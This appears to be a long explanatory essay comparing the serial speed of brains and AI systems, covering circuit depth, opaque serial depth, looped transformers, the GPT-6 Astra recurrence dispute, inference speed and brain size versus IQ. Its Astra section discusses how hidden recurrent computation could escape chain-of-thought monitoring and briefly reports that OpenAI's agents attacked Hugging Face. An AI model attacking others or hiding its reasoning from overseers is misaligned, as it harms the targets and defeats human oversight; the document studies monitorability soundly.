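Long chains of thought also require somewhere to keep intermediate results. Bostrom puts the capacity of working memory at four or five chunks. A chunk is anything a person can treat as one item, so the digits 1, 0, 6 and 6 are four chunks to a child but may be one to a historian.

Even trivial arithmetic uses much of a person's working memory. *A Cognitive Neural Architecture Able to Learn and Communicate through Natural Language* lists the mental steps in adding two to each of the digits 6, 3, 9 and 4. The person holds the four digits in mind, attends to the 6, recalls that six plus two is eight, says "eight", goes back to the list, attends to the 3, and so on. Throughout, the person also has to remember the instruction and their place in the list. If they forget any of these, they can't continue, however easy the next addition is.

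Mistakes also accumulate. If a person gets each step right with probability *p*, and one wrong step spoils the result, the chance of getting through *n* steps is

$$p^n$$

If a person gets each step right 99% of the time, they would complete 100 steps correctly 37% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. If they notice and fix nine in ten of their mistakes, accuracy per step rises to 99.9%, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly rises to 37%. The 99% is only an example, and real accuracy varies with the task and the person.

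Brains may also stop some errors from growing. In Zylberberg and colleagues' model, mental actions compete, and when one wins, the brain turns a noisy, graded signal into a definite choice. The next step starts from that choice, so the noise isn't carried forward, much as retyping a smudged letter removes the smudges. But if the choice is wrong, the next step starts from an error that is as definite as a correct choice would have been.

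### What pen and paper add

In 1936 Alan Turing described the imaginary machine that became the standard model of computation. He based it on a person calculating on paper, whose memory "is necessarily limited". The machine has a small number of internal states and a tape divided into squares. At each step it reads one square, and its state and the symbol on that square determine what it writes and where it moves next. *A neuronal device for the control of multi-step computations* (Zylberberg, Paz and colleagues, 2013) presents a network of simulated neurons that works on the same principle.

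To multiply 47 by 86 in their head, a person has to remember that 47 times 6 is 282 while working out that 47 times 80 is 3,760. On paper they can write 282 down and forget it. The method also works for two 20-digit numbers, which need 400 multiplications of single digits, because the person never has to think about more than a few digits at once. Anyone with enough paper and patience can follow a chain of steps of any length. Paper also lets a person go back to the last correct line after a mistake and hand an unfinished calculation to somebody else.

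Writing down intermediate results doesn't make the steps faster. Each one must pass through the person's central bottleneck, and reading and writing take extra time, since human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits of information per second. Writing also doesn't prevent every error. William Shanks, an English amateur mathematician, spent years calculating pi by hand and published 707 decimal places in 1873. In the 1940s D. F. Ferguson discovered that the digits were wrong from the 528th onwards. A laptop can calculate all 707 correctly in well under a second.

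External tools therefore give people some of a machine's advantages, as Chollet argued, but not its speed. Some calculations that a machine could finish in an afternoon would still take a person a lifetime.

### What counts as a step

In his lecture notes, the philosopher Ron Mallon objects that the number of steps in a task depends on how much each step includes. Clicking a "print" button is one step for the user, but the computer has to print every letter. Similarly, a hundred neural steps might involve far more work than a hundred instructions in a program. Mallon adds that a program that manipulates symbols could run in parallel. This counts against Feldman's argument that such programs are poor models of the mind, but it doesn't affect Feldman's estimate of how many steps a brain takes.

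Research on single neurons supports the objection about complexity. A neuron receives its inputs on dendrites, branching fibres that can do some processing themselves. Many synapses on dendrites have NMDA receptors, molecular gates that open fully only when a chemical signal arrives while the nearby voltage is already raised. Several inputs close together on one branch can therefore have a much bigger effect than the same inputs spread across the cell. The simple weighted sum that an artificial unit computes doesn't capture this effect.

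In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tested how large an artificial network has to be to imitate a single neuron. They took a detailed computer simulation of a neuron from a rat's cortex, fed it random inputs, and trained networks to predict its spikes to the millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

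If each neural step were equivalent to eight layers, a hundred steps would be equivalent to 800. That would be a substantial correction to the rule, but still leave a brain far behind a processor with two billion cycles per second. The figure of 800 may also be too high, because the networks were copying a simulation rather than recordings from a living cell. More importantly, a system can be hard to imitate without doing anything useful, just as the path of a falling leaf takes a great deal of calculation to predict even though the leaf isn't solving a problem.

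Counting clock cycles has the opposite fault, because a processor needs many cycles to do one useful piece of work. An A100, for example, spends 6,000 or more on even a tiny matrix multiplication. The factor of ten million therefore compares the speeds of two kinds of component and shouldn't be read as the ratio between the speeds of two minds.

The order in which neurons fire also carries information, which further complicates the count. Feldman thought a neuron could send only a few bits at a time, because its firing rate varies within a narrow range and noise would drown out any finer code. But a neuron with a stronger input reaches its threshold sooner, so the firing order reflects which inputs are stronger. Six neurons that fire once each can do so in 720 different orders, whereas counting how many of the six had fired would distinguish only seven cases. Thorpe and Gautrais simulated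 the early stages of vision with about 700,000 neurons, allowed each input neuron one spike per picture, and found that the network could still pick out edges at different angles. VanRullen and Thorpe later built a four-layer model on this principle that detected faces about as well as the best programs of its day.

Precise timing lets each step pass on more information, but it doesn't increase the number of steps per second. It also blurs the boundaries between steps. In Thorpe and Gautrais's simulation, the strongest signals arrived first, and later layers began to fire while earlier ones were still active. Treves, Rolls and Simmen (1997) similarly argue that neighbouring neurons could exchange feedback even during very fast recognition, because real neurons change continuously rather than in fixed time steps. A hundred steps per second is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate. The evidence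 is compatible with a few hundred, but not with a million.

### Whether slow problems need long chains

The hundred-step rule limits what a brain can do in a second. But a problem that takes a person an hour may not require 3,600 times as many steps, because the person may be slow for other reasons. Someone adding up 1,000 numbers performs 999 additions in a row because a central bottleneck limits them to one at a time. Five hundred helpers could add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds.

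In a visual example from Hopfield, people spot an x among dozens of broken T shapes in about 200 milliseconds, however many Ts there are. To find a broken L among the same Ts, they have to inspect the shapes one after another, so each additional T makes the search longer. A machine with a separate L-detector for every position could check them all at once. The fact that people think serially about a task is therefore weak evidence that a faster serial machine would have any special advantage at it.

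But dividing up a problem can require more hardware than a brain has. A chess player usually has about 30 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means considering around 730 million positions. Looking eight moves ahead means considering more than 650 billion, over seven times the number of neurons in the brain. The brain therefore couldn't give each position its own neuron, but a mind that examined the positions one after another could reuse the same circuit for all of them, given enough time.

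## How much serial computation AI systems can do, and what it buys

Fast serial steps give a mind a special advantage only if some problems require long chains of them. We can't tell from how people work whether any do, because people may work through a task step by step only because of their central bottleneck. Computer scientists approach the question by asking how deep a circuit has to be to solve a problem.

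A circuit breaks a calculation into gates, each of which does one simple operation, such as adding two numbers. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. If every gate has its own processor, the depth determines how long the calculation takes. Adding eight numbers in pairs takes seven gates but has a depth of three.

A designer can make almost any circuit shallow by making it enormous. At the extreme, the circuit is a lookup table with the answer to every possible input. For a problem with 100 yes-or-no inputs, that table would need about 10<sup>30</sup> entries. Depth is therefore a useful measure only for circuits of reasonable size, which usually means that the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of inputs.

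### Problems that may have no shortcut

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) calls a problem parallel if a circuit of reasonable size can solve it with a depth that grows no faster than some fixed power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. For a million inputs, the logarithm is about 20 and its square is about 400. The paper calls all other problems inherently serial.

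Some problems that ordinary programs can solve efficiently are thought to be inherently serial, though nobody has proved this for any of them. The belief rests on a family of problems called P-complete. A parallel method for any one of these would provide a parallel method for every problem that ordinary programs can solve efficiently, and decades of work have not produced one.

One of these problems is to predict a pattern called Rule 110. It starts with a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. In the next row, each cell's value depends on its old value and those of its two neighbours.

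| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The row 0001000 becomes 0011000, then 0111000, then 1101000. A machine can update all the cells in a row at once, so each row is easy to compute from the one before. But it is hard to find the millionth row without working out all the earlier rows.

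Some similar patterns do have a shortcut. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. A cell's value 1,024 rows later can be found by applying the same test to the cells 1,024 places to its left and right in the starting row. Rule 110 almost certainly has no general shortcut of this kind. With the right starting row, it can imitate any computer program, so a fast way to predict Rule 110 would also be a fast way to predict the result of every program.

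The Serial Scaling Hypothesis is that many important tasks, including planning, mathematical reasoning and simulating physical systems, are like Rule 110, so AI can't master them through more parallel computing alone. The argument about physics is similar to the one about Rule 110. Colliding billiard balls can be arranged to imitate a computer, so a method that could always predict where the balls end up would have to be able to run any program.

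Liu and colleagues acknowledge three limits to this argument. It concerns the worst cases, and a parallel method might handle most cases that arise in practice. An approximate answer may also be good enough. For example, an engineer can calculate the pressure in a gas tank without tracking each molecule. And for some harder problems, such as many puzzles with vast numbers of combinations, the main obstacle is the total amount of computing.

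The case is therefore very strong for Rule 110 but weaker for mathematical questions in general. Some mathematical questions surely need long chains of steps, but the theory doesn't show what share of the questions people care about need them.

### Why a single forward pass is shallow

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. *The Specter Of Neuralese* puts the number at around 100 for today's most advanced models. Attention carries information between tokens, but only from lower layers to higher ones, so the longest chain of steps in a forward pass goes through each layer once. A longer prompt adds parallel computation but hardly any serial steps.

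Suppose a network has only enough layers to compute 100 rows of Rule 110. If it had to produce row 1,000 in a single pass, its output would be a guess unless it used a regularity that happens to hold for that starting row.

In *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models*, Keiblinger (2025) tested this limit with short computer programs in which some instructions make the program skip ahead. Whether an instruction runs depends on earlier results, so nobody can tell how the program ends without following it from the start. Transformers' accuracy fell sharply when the chains of instructions got long. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one item at a time and updates its memory after each, could follow much longer chains with a single layer.

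Transformers replaced LSTMs partly because LSTMs are slow to train. A transformer can process every token of a training text at the same time, but an LSTM has to finish one token before it starts the next. Keiblinger argues that this trade-off is unavoidable, because a network that can process a whole sequence in parallel can't carry out every step-by-step calculation. Forward passes are therefore shallow because designers chose faster training, not because digital hardware required it.

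Chain of thought makes up for much of this. Each token a model writes goes back in at the bottom layer, so a chain of 1,000 tokens in a 100-layer network can pass through up to 100,000 layers in sequence. The model could find row 1,000 of Rule 110 by writing out every row in turn, as a person would on paper. But each token carries very little information from the top of the network back to the bottom, at most about 17 bits.

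A model can work in many rounds without doing much serial computation. Diffusion models, which make most AI-generated images, start from random noise and refine it over many rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a diffusion model whose network has a fixed depth can't solve inherently serial problems, even with infinitely many rounds.

### Counting the steps

Layers are a poor unit of depth because designers disagree about what counts as one. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count gates instead. A gate combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through these gates that doesn't pass through anything a person can read, such as a token in a chain of thought. For an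 ordinary transformer, that is the depth of one forward pass.

The worked example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The hidden units turn negative sums into zero.

- **First hidden layer:** each unit multiplies the input by a weight (one step) and removes negative values (one step), for a depth of 2.
- **Second hidden layer:** each unit multiplies its four inputs by weights (one step), adds the four products in pairs (two steps) and removes negative values (one step), for a depth of 4.
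- **Output:** the unit multiplies four inputs by weights (one step) and adds the products (two steps), for a depth of 3.

The total is 9. By the same method, Google's Gemma 3 27B, a model with 27 billion weights, has a depth of at most

$$11{,}322+20\log_2 T$$

where *T* is the number of tokens it is processing. At the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens, the second term adds only 340, for a total of 11,662. This is an upper bound because Brown-Cohen and colleagues found one circuit of that depth that does what the model does, and a shallower one may exist.

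The steps counted in this figure are smaller than the hundred or so steps that a brain can take in a second, so the two counts are not comparable. A gate combines two numbers, whereas a neuron combines signals from about a thousand other neurons. By this method, an artificial unit with 1,000 inputs has a depth of 12, because it needs one multiplication, ten rounds of addition and one threshold. A hundred such units in a row would have a depth of 1,200, and a real neuron is more complicated.

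The count also depends on what a gate may do. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. They get a depth of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, a model with a billion weights, compared with 4,490 under the earlier rules. Their approximate formula for a standard transformer with *L* layers, activations that are lists of *d* numbers, and a text of *S* tokens is

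$$L\,(4\log_2 d+\log_2 S+17)$$

with each logarithm rounded up. A model with 100 layers, lists of 16,384 numbers and a text of about a million tokens would have a depth of 9,300. Doubling *d* would add only 400, but doubling the number of layers would double the depth.

Developers have mostly made models larger in ways other than adding depth. Sheffield and colleagues, working at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that the depth of open models has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of weights they use per token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, they expect depth to grow by a factor of about 1.22 a year, doubling every three to four years. By their count, no open model that reasons in ordinary text has a depth above 17,000. Developers have instead given models more serial computation by having them write longer chains of thought.

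A large depth can also come from trivial work. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually large depth because each of its 61 layers twice runs a procedure that repeatedly rescales just 16 numbers. Sheffield and colleagues attribute 12,200 steps to this rescaling, which involves nothing the model has learned, and they consider the high count a flaw in their measure.

### Running the same layers again

A model can also get more depth by running some of its layers several times before it writes a token, a technique called recurrent depth. A model that uses it is called a looped transformer. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues trained one with 3.5 billion weights in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). Each token goes through two layers, then repeatedly through a block of four, then through two more. With 32 loops, the model's eight layers give a depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

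More loops improved the model's results up to a point. On a test of easy science questions, it scored 49% with four loops, 65% with eight, 69% with 16 and 70% with 32. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, it answered no questions correctly with one loop and up to 42% correctly with 32. The comparison with one loop is a little unfair, because the model had learned to rely on looping.

A better comparison is a model without loops that Geiping and colleagues trained with the same number of weights and the same data as the looped model. After 180 billion tokens, it solved about 2% of the GSM8K problems, while the looped model solved about 10%. But the looped model did far more arithmetic per token, so the result doesn't show whether the benefit came from depth or simply from more computing.

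Training the looped model took about as much computing as training an ordinary model with 32 billion weights. OLMo-2-32B, an ordinary model of that size, had also been trained on 800 billion tokens when it was tested. The looped model scored slightly higher on GSM8K with written reasoning (34.6% compared with 32.4%) but much lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (31% compared with 59%). This pattern would make sense if serial steps help with reasoning while knowledge needs more weights, but differences in the models' training data could also explain some of it.

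The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka describes a June 2025 study that supports this. Reusing layers barely changed how much a model could memorise but improved its results on multi-step mathematics. He also reports a September 2026 comparison, called SMELT, of looped and ordinary models matched on compute per token, number of weights and memory use. The looped models needed an estimated 7% to 18% less training compute to reach the same quality, a useful but modest saving.

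Each loop also takes time. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that it adds another full pass through the repeated block and usually requires the model to store another set of keys and values. Larger looped models have used few loops. The largest published one, with 20 billion weights, goes through its loop only twice, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

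In early September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model GPT-6 Astra used recurrent depth. According to Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026), the report said that the model used the technique only to a limited extent and that its chain of thought should remain readable.

The report alarmed AI safety researchers because people can read a chain of thought but not what happens inside a loop. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, notes that chains of thought were essential to finding out why OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Several of the experts he quotes worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

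OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not say whether Astra has loops. Raschka thinks it probably does, but points out that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit the statement. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra has three or four loops. It also quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who asked whether OpenAI could easily add more loops later.

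An informal test that month tried to measure how many steps Astra can take without writing anything down. The tester gave several OpenAI models long lists of simple instructions, such as "b = b − d", and asked for the final value of one variable, with no written reasoning. The longest lists Astra could solve half the time were about four times as long as those of the next best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and seven times as long as those of GPT-4.

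The tester then noticed that Astra could predict some of the answers without doing every step because, for example, multiplication and division make some results more likely than others. On new versions of the test that ruled out the most obvious shortcuts, all the models did worse, but Astra still managed about three times as many steps as the others.

This result is compatible with Pachocki's claim, because training can teach a model to use the same layers more efficiently. The comparison may also depend on how he measures depth. In some looped designs, the early loops for one token can read what the later loops stored for previous tokens. A hidden chain of steps could then run through the whole text and grow with the text's length, even if each token went through only a few loops. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra works this way.

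*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate that a model needs only about 1.3 times as many layers to handle tasks twice as long without written reasoning. Its author, who worked on the estimate, has little confidence in the exact number because the models differed in more than depth. If the estimate is roughly right, even a modest increase in depth could matter.

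But a model may have much hidden depth and make little use of it. Google's DiffusionGemma refines a whole block of text over up to 48 rounds. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculate that its maximum depth is 608,016 if nobody can read what it passes from one round to the next, nearly 29 times the figure for the ordinary model it is based on. When they reduced that information to the eight most likely tokens at each position, the model did just as well on tests of mathematics, science and programming. Most of these tokens were guesses at words in the final text. If people can read these guesses, the maximum depth falls to 23,571, only 1.1 times that of the ordinary model.

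### Why fast chips don't think ten million times faster

The speed of a chain of thought depends on how quickly a model can write tokens, and the main limit is usually how fast the chip can fetch the weights for each one from memory. Suppose a model uses 50 billion weights per token, stored as one byte each, and the chip's memory supplies 8 terabytes per second, as on NVIDIA's B200. The time per token is then at least

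$$\frac{50\times10^{9}}{8\times10^{12}}=0.00625\text{ seconds}$$

or 6.25 milliseconds, which allows 160 tokens per second. People talk at about 150 words a minute, or 3.3 tokens per second, so the model writes roughly fifty times as fast as a person speaks. That is a large advantage, but nowhere near Bostrom's factor of ten million. A faster clock wouldn't help this chip at all, because it spends most of its time waiting for memory.

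Operators can split the weights among several chips, so each reads only its own share. Eight chips could read all the weights in under a millisecond. But the layers still have to run in order, and on an NVIDIA A100 any matrix multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds. If the newer chips were no faster at this, and each of 100 layers needed four multiplications in a row, a token would take at least 1.8 milliseconds. That would limit the model to about 550 tokens per second, however many chips it ran on.

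Engineers can get past this limit when the next few words are easy to guess. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model then checks them all in a single forward pass. It keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and supplies the next token itself. If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability *α*, a draft of *k* tokens yields on average

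$$\frac{1-\alpha^{k+1}}{1-\alpha}$$

tokens per pass. With *α* = 0.8 and *k* = 4, that is about 3.4 tokens. The method saves the most time on predictable text, so it helps least at the points where a model has something difficult to work out.

In May 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measured 1,038 tokens per second for a single user of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, running on eight NVIDIA Blackwell B200 chips with speculative decoding. Maverick uses only 17 billion weights per token. The company measured 2,522 tokens per second on hardware from Cerebras, which makes chips the size of a dinner plate and keeps the weights in memory on the chip. A Cerebras chip's memory is more than 2,000 times as fast as a B200's, but the model ran only about 2.4 times as fast, because other delays limit the speed once memory is no longer the main constraint.

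The start-up Taalas went further in February 2026 by building the weights of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, permanently into a chip's circuits. It claimed about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, or roughly 5,000 times the speed of speech. Llama 3.1 8B is small and far weaker than the best models, and the chip can't run any other model.

Tokens are also an imperfect measure of thought. A person can see at a glance that a chess move is bad, while a model may write hundreds of tokens to reach the same conclusion. By Sumner's figures, the copies of Claude in the Bun project wrote more than three times as fast as people talk, but each did only about a third as much work per hour as an engineer.

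Counting layers gives another rough comparison. At 160 tokens per second, a 100-layer model computes 16,000 layers per second, 160 times the roughly 100 serial steps a brain can take in that time. If each neural step is equivalent to eight layers, as Beniaguev and colleagues' simulated neuron might suggest, the advantage falls to 20 times. Neither ratio is reliable, but by either one, today's large models seem much closer to brains in serial speed than clock rates imply.

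### Thinking longer or trying more often

An operator with 64,000 tokens to use on a problem can have one copy write them all, or have 64 copies write 1,000 each and take a vote. Both take a similar amount of computation, although one long chain takes somewhat more because the model has to process more earlier text for each new token. The 64 copies finish much sooner.

If a problem needs a long chain of reasoning, a majority vote among copies that stop early is almost useless. Suppose a yes-or-no question takes 10,000 tokens to work out, and a copy that stops after 1,000 is right 51% of the time. Even if the copies' errors were independent, the vote would need nearly 7,000 copies to be right 95% of the time. If each copy were right 50.1% of the time, it would need almost 680,000.

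In the 2025 paper *Let Me Think!*, Parsa Mirtaheri and colleagues found a gap of this kind by giving models puzzles about which points in a network are connected. A model can solve such a puzzle by following the links one after another, but it has to guess if its chain of thought stops too early. They showed that, for some networks, one long chain can be worth exponentially many short ones. They chose the puzzles for their serial structure, so the result shows that such a large gap is possible but not that it is typical.

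Evidence from ordinary tests is more mixed. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to reason in 2025, the model's chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and taking a vote among many attempts raised it to 86.7%. Longer reasoning probably caused much of the first increase, but the training may also have improved how the model reasoned. The second increase shows that parallel attempts can help even a model that already reasons at length.

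In a 2025 experiment with their model s1, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues changed only the length of the model's chain of thought. Whenever the model was about to finish, they added the word "Wait", which often made it check its work. This raised its score on the same competition from 50% to 57%, or two more correct answers out of 30. Adding the word too often sent the model into repetitive loops.

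Two other studies from 2025 compared longer reasoning with parallel attempts on equal budgets and reached opposite conclusions. Soumya Suvra Ghosal and colleagues also used prompts to make models keep thinking. Accuracy rose at first and then fell, and a vote among separate attempts was up to 20% more accurate for the same number of tokens. Aman Sharma and Paras Chopra had models build on their own earlier attempts, which beat a vote among independent attempts in 95.6% of comparisons.

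The difference may come from how the extra tokens were used. A model told to continue after it has found the answer can do little except reconsider that answer, while a second attempt that starts from the first can correct a particular mistake. Tran and Kiela found that a single agent usually matches or beats a team with the same budget, which fits this explanation.

Longer reasoning can also make models less accurate. In 2025 Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, designed tasks on which this happens. In one, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange, and that there is a 61% chance the apple is a Red Delicious, then asked how many fruits it has. When Claude models reasoned for longer, they were more likely to try to use the irrelevant percentage. OpenAI's models resisted such distractions better but tended to apply a standard solution whenever a question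 resembled a famous problem.

Michael Hassid and colleagues sampled many chains of thought for the same question and found that the shortest was up to 34.5% more accurate than the longest. A model may keep writing because it has made an error, so the length could be a result of the error, and the finding doesn't show that cutting the long chains short would have helped. An operator can still use the pattern by starting many copies, stopping as soon as the first few finish, and taking a vote among their answers.

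Time also limits the length of a single chain. At 160 tokens per second, a model can write 576,000 tokens in an hour, so an operator who wants more within that hour has to use more copies or faster hardware.

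## Brain size and intelligence among humans

Someone with spare hardware can start more copies of a digital mind or build a single larger one. Sotala expects a larger mind to be more intelligent, partly because people with bigger brains tend to score higher on intelligence tests. This tendency is real, but it is too weak to predict a person's score from brain size alone with much accuracy.

### Measuring brains and intelligence

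Researchers measure the volume of a living brain with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). The scanner divides the head into small cubes, about a millimetre wide in the largest studies. Software classifies each cube as grey matter (which contains most of the cell bodies and synapses), white matter (mostly insulated axons) or fluid, then adds up the cubes to calculate the volume.

No single test measures intelligence well, so researchers prefer to give several. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis, a statistical method, summarises what the scores have in common as one number, the general factor of intelligence, or *g*. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) used four short tests: completing visual patterns, matching symbols to digits, solving word and number problems, and tapping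 numbers and letters in alternating order. After adjustment for age and sex, *g* accounted for 32% of the variation in scores. The rest was specific to one test or due to chance. An IQ score also summarises several tests, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

### How strong the link is

The first MRI study of brain size and intelligence, in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51 between brain volume and IQ in 20 men. Larger studies found weaker correlations. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues collected 454 correlations from 194 separate samples, with more than 26,000 people, in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (2022). Among healthy people, the average correlation with overall IQ was 0.24.

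Earlier meta-analyses had disagreed, with average correlations of 0.33 in 2005, 0.24 in 2015 and 0.31 in 2017. The 2017 analysis put the correlation for the best tests at about 0.40. Part of the disagreement comes from whether the averages were corrected for narrow samples. If a study tests only students, for example, their IQs vary less than those of the whole population, which makes the correlation look weaker. The 2005 and 2017 analyses corrected for this, but the 2015 average of 0.24 was uncorrected. When Pietschnig and colleagues made the correction, it rose to 0.29. They could do this for only 69 of their 123 healthy samples, because the other studies had not reported how much IQ varied.

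The measured correlation between brain size and intelligence also depends on the tests used. In healthy people, it was 0.31 for tests that measure *g* very well and 0.19 for tests one grade below. Poor tests add random error to the scores, which makes any real link look weaker. However, the seven samples with the lowest-rated tests averaged 0.33, with a wide margin of error.

Pietschnig and colleagues tested how much such choices affect the result by analysing their data in 432 reasonable ways, varying the age and health of the participants, the quality of the tests and the method of averaging. The correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, all below the 2017 figure of 0.40, and three quarters of them were no higher than 0.26.

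Some published correlations between brain size and intelligence are probably too high, because researchers are more likely to report large correlations than small ones. Among healthy people, published correlations averaged 0.25 and those that researchers supplied privately averaged 0.21, though this difference could be due to chance. Two methods of estimating the results of missing studies lowered the published average to 0.21 and 0.20. Other methods revealed no suspicious patterns among statistically significant results. Publication bias has therefore probably inflated the correlation a little, but it can't account for all of it.

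A single large study can avoid publication bias if the researchers announce their plans before they analyse the data. Cox and colleagues did this with UK Biobank, a health study of British adults, and so did Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*. Cox and colleagues had scans and at least one test score for 18,426 people, and estimated a correlation of 0.276 between brain volume and *g*. Nave and colleagues found only 0.19 among 13,608 people, but their main test had 13 questions and a two-minute limit. When people took it more than once, their scores correlated at only 0.60 to 0.69. Dividing a correlation by the square root of this reliability estimates what a test without random error would have shown:

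$$\frac{0.19}{\sqrt{0.60}}\approx 0.25$$

These studies agree well, but they are not independent. Many of the same people took part in both UK Biobank studies, and about 8,000 of Cox and colleagues' participants make up three tenths of the sample in the 2022 meta-analysis. The UK Biobank volunteers were over 40, better off than average and almost all of European descent, so the exact figure may differ in other populations.

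### What a correlation of 0.24 means

If a person's brain volume is *z* standard deviations above average and the correlation is *r*, the best prediction of their IQ is

$$100+15\,r\,z$$

The correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ means that a brain one standard deviation larger than average is associated with an IQ 3.6 points higher. Brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ (the square of the correlation).

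Brain size accounts for about 6% of the variance in IQ, so exceptions are common. Among people with brains of the same size, the standard deviation of IQ would be 14.6 instead of 15. If both traits follow bell curves, then in a random pair of people, the one with the bigger brain has the higher IQ about 58% of the time.

### Whether bigger brains cause higher scores

Something else that affects both brain size and test scores could explain the correlation. Taller people tend to have larger brains, and a well-fed child may grow a bigger head and also learn more at school. Nave and colleagues found that adjusting for height lowered their correlation only from 0.21 to 0.19. Adjusting for genetic ancestry, or for birthplace and neighbourhood deprivation, also left it at 0.19. But deprivation was measured where people lived as adults, decades after their brains had grown, so it is a poor check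 on childhood nutrition.

Genes seem to matter much more than upbringing for brain size, at least in rich countries. In a Dutch sample of twins and their siblings, genetic differences accounted for about 90% of the variation in total brain volume, according to *What Twin Studies Tell Us About the Heritability of Brain Development*. The share could be much lower where some children go hungry and others don't.

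Comparing siblings controls better for upbringing, because siblings usually share parents, a home and a neighbourhood. If family advantages produced the whole link between brain size and intelligence, the sibling with the bigger brain would score no higher on average. An early study, *Brain size does not predict general cognitive ability within families*, found a correlation of almost zero in 36 pairs of siblings. But a study that small has less than a one-in-five chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.18.

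*The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) reports a positive correlation between brain size and intelligence within families in a sample of 1,022 people, after correcting for measurement error. In a second sample of 2,698 people, the within-family correlation between head circumference and intelligence was 0.19. Family circumstances therefore can't explain the whole link. But siblings can still differ in other ways that affect both brain growth and test scores, such as a premature birth or a serious illness. They also inherit different genes, and a gene might enlarge the brain and improve thinking by separate routes.

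A genetic correlation measures how far the same genetic variants are associated with two traits. For brain volume and intelligence, *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* reports a genetic correlation of 0.24, and *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports 0.23. This overlap doesn't show whether one trait affects the other, so Lee and colleagues looked for an asymmetry. If bigger brains lead to more education, variants that enlarge the brain should generally be associated with more schooling, but many variants associated with more schooling should be unrelated to brain size, because people stay in school for other reasons too. The data fitted this pattern.

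Schooling is an imperfect stand-in for intelligence. A study of American adolescents, *Associations Between Polygenic Scores for Cognitive and Non-cognitive Factors of Educational Attainment*, separated the genetic variants behind educational success into those related to cognitive ability and those related to other qualities. Both groups of variants were associated with larger brains, the cognitive group more strongly. Some of the association between brain size and schooling may therefore have little to do with intelligence.

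Genetic data can also help check whether general growth explains the link. *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* uses inheritance as a natural experiment, since chance determines which of a parent's genetic variants a child receives. Variants for a larger head in infancy were associated with higher intelligence, but variants for greater birth weight or length were not. The method assumes that the head-size variants affect intelligence only through head size, which nobody can fully test.

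In *Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence With Genetic Methods*, Lee and Morris (2025) consider genetic evidence of this kind much stronger than most observational evidence about causes, partly because many of the results also hold within families. The sibling and genetic studies have different weaknesses but similar results, so brain size probably has a small causal effect on intelligence. If the whole sibling correlation is causal, an extra standard deviation of brain volume adds about 2.7 IQ points.

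### Why men's larger brains don't give them higher scores

On average, men's brains are larger than women's by about 1.41 standard deviations, but Cox and colleagues describe average differences in intelligence between the sexes as extremely modest or nil. If extra volume had the same effect between the sexes as it has within each sex, men would score higher by

$$15\times0.24\times1.41\approx 5\text{ IQ points}$$

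Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of 0.26 between brain volume and intelligence in both healthy men and healthy women. However, the difference in volume between the average man and the average woman does not go with a difference in scores.

Men also have larger bodies, and some of their extra brain tissue may serve those bodies without improving reasoning. If so, total volume is the wrong measure of the brain tissue available for reasoning. Or women's brains may make up for their smaller volume in other ways. Nave and colleagues mention that women have a thicker cortex on average, and Cox and colleagues cite evidence that people whose neurons have sparser, better-organised branches tend to score higher. Nobody has shown that such differences account for the missing five points. On either explanation, brains can differ considerably in size without differing in general intelligence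 if they are also organised or used differently.

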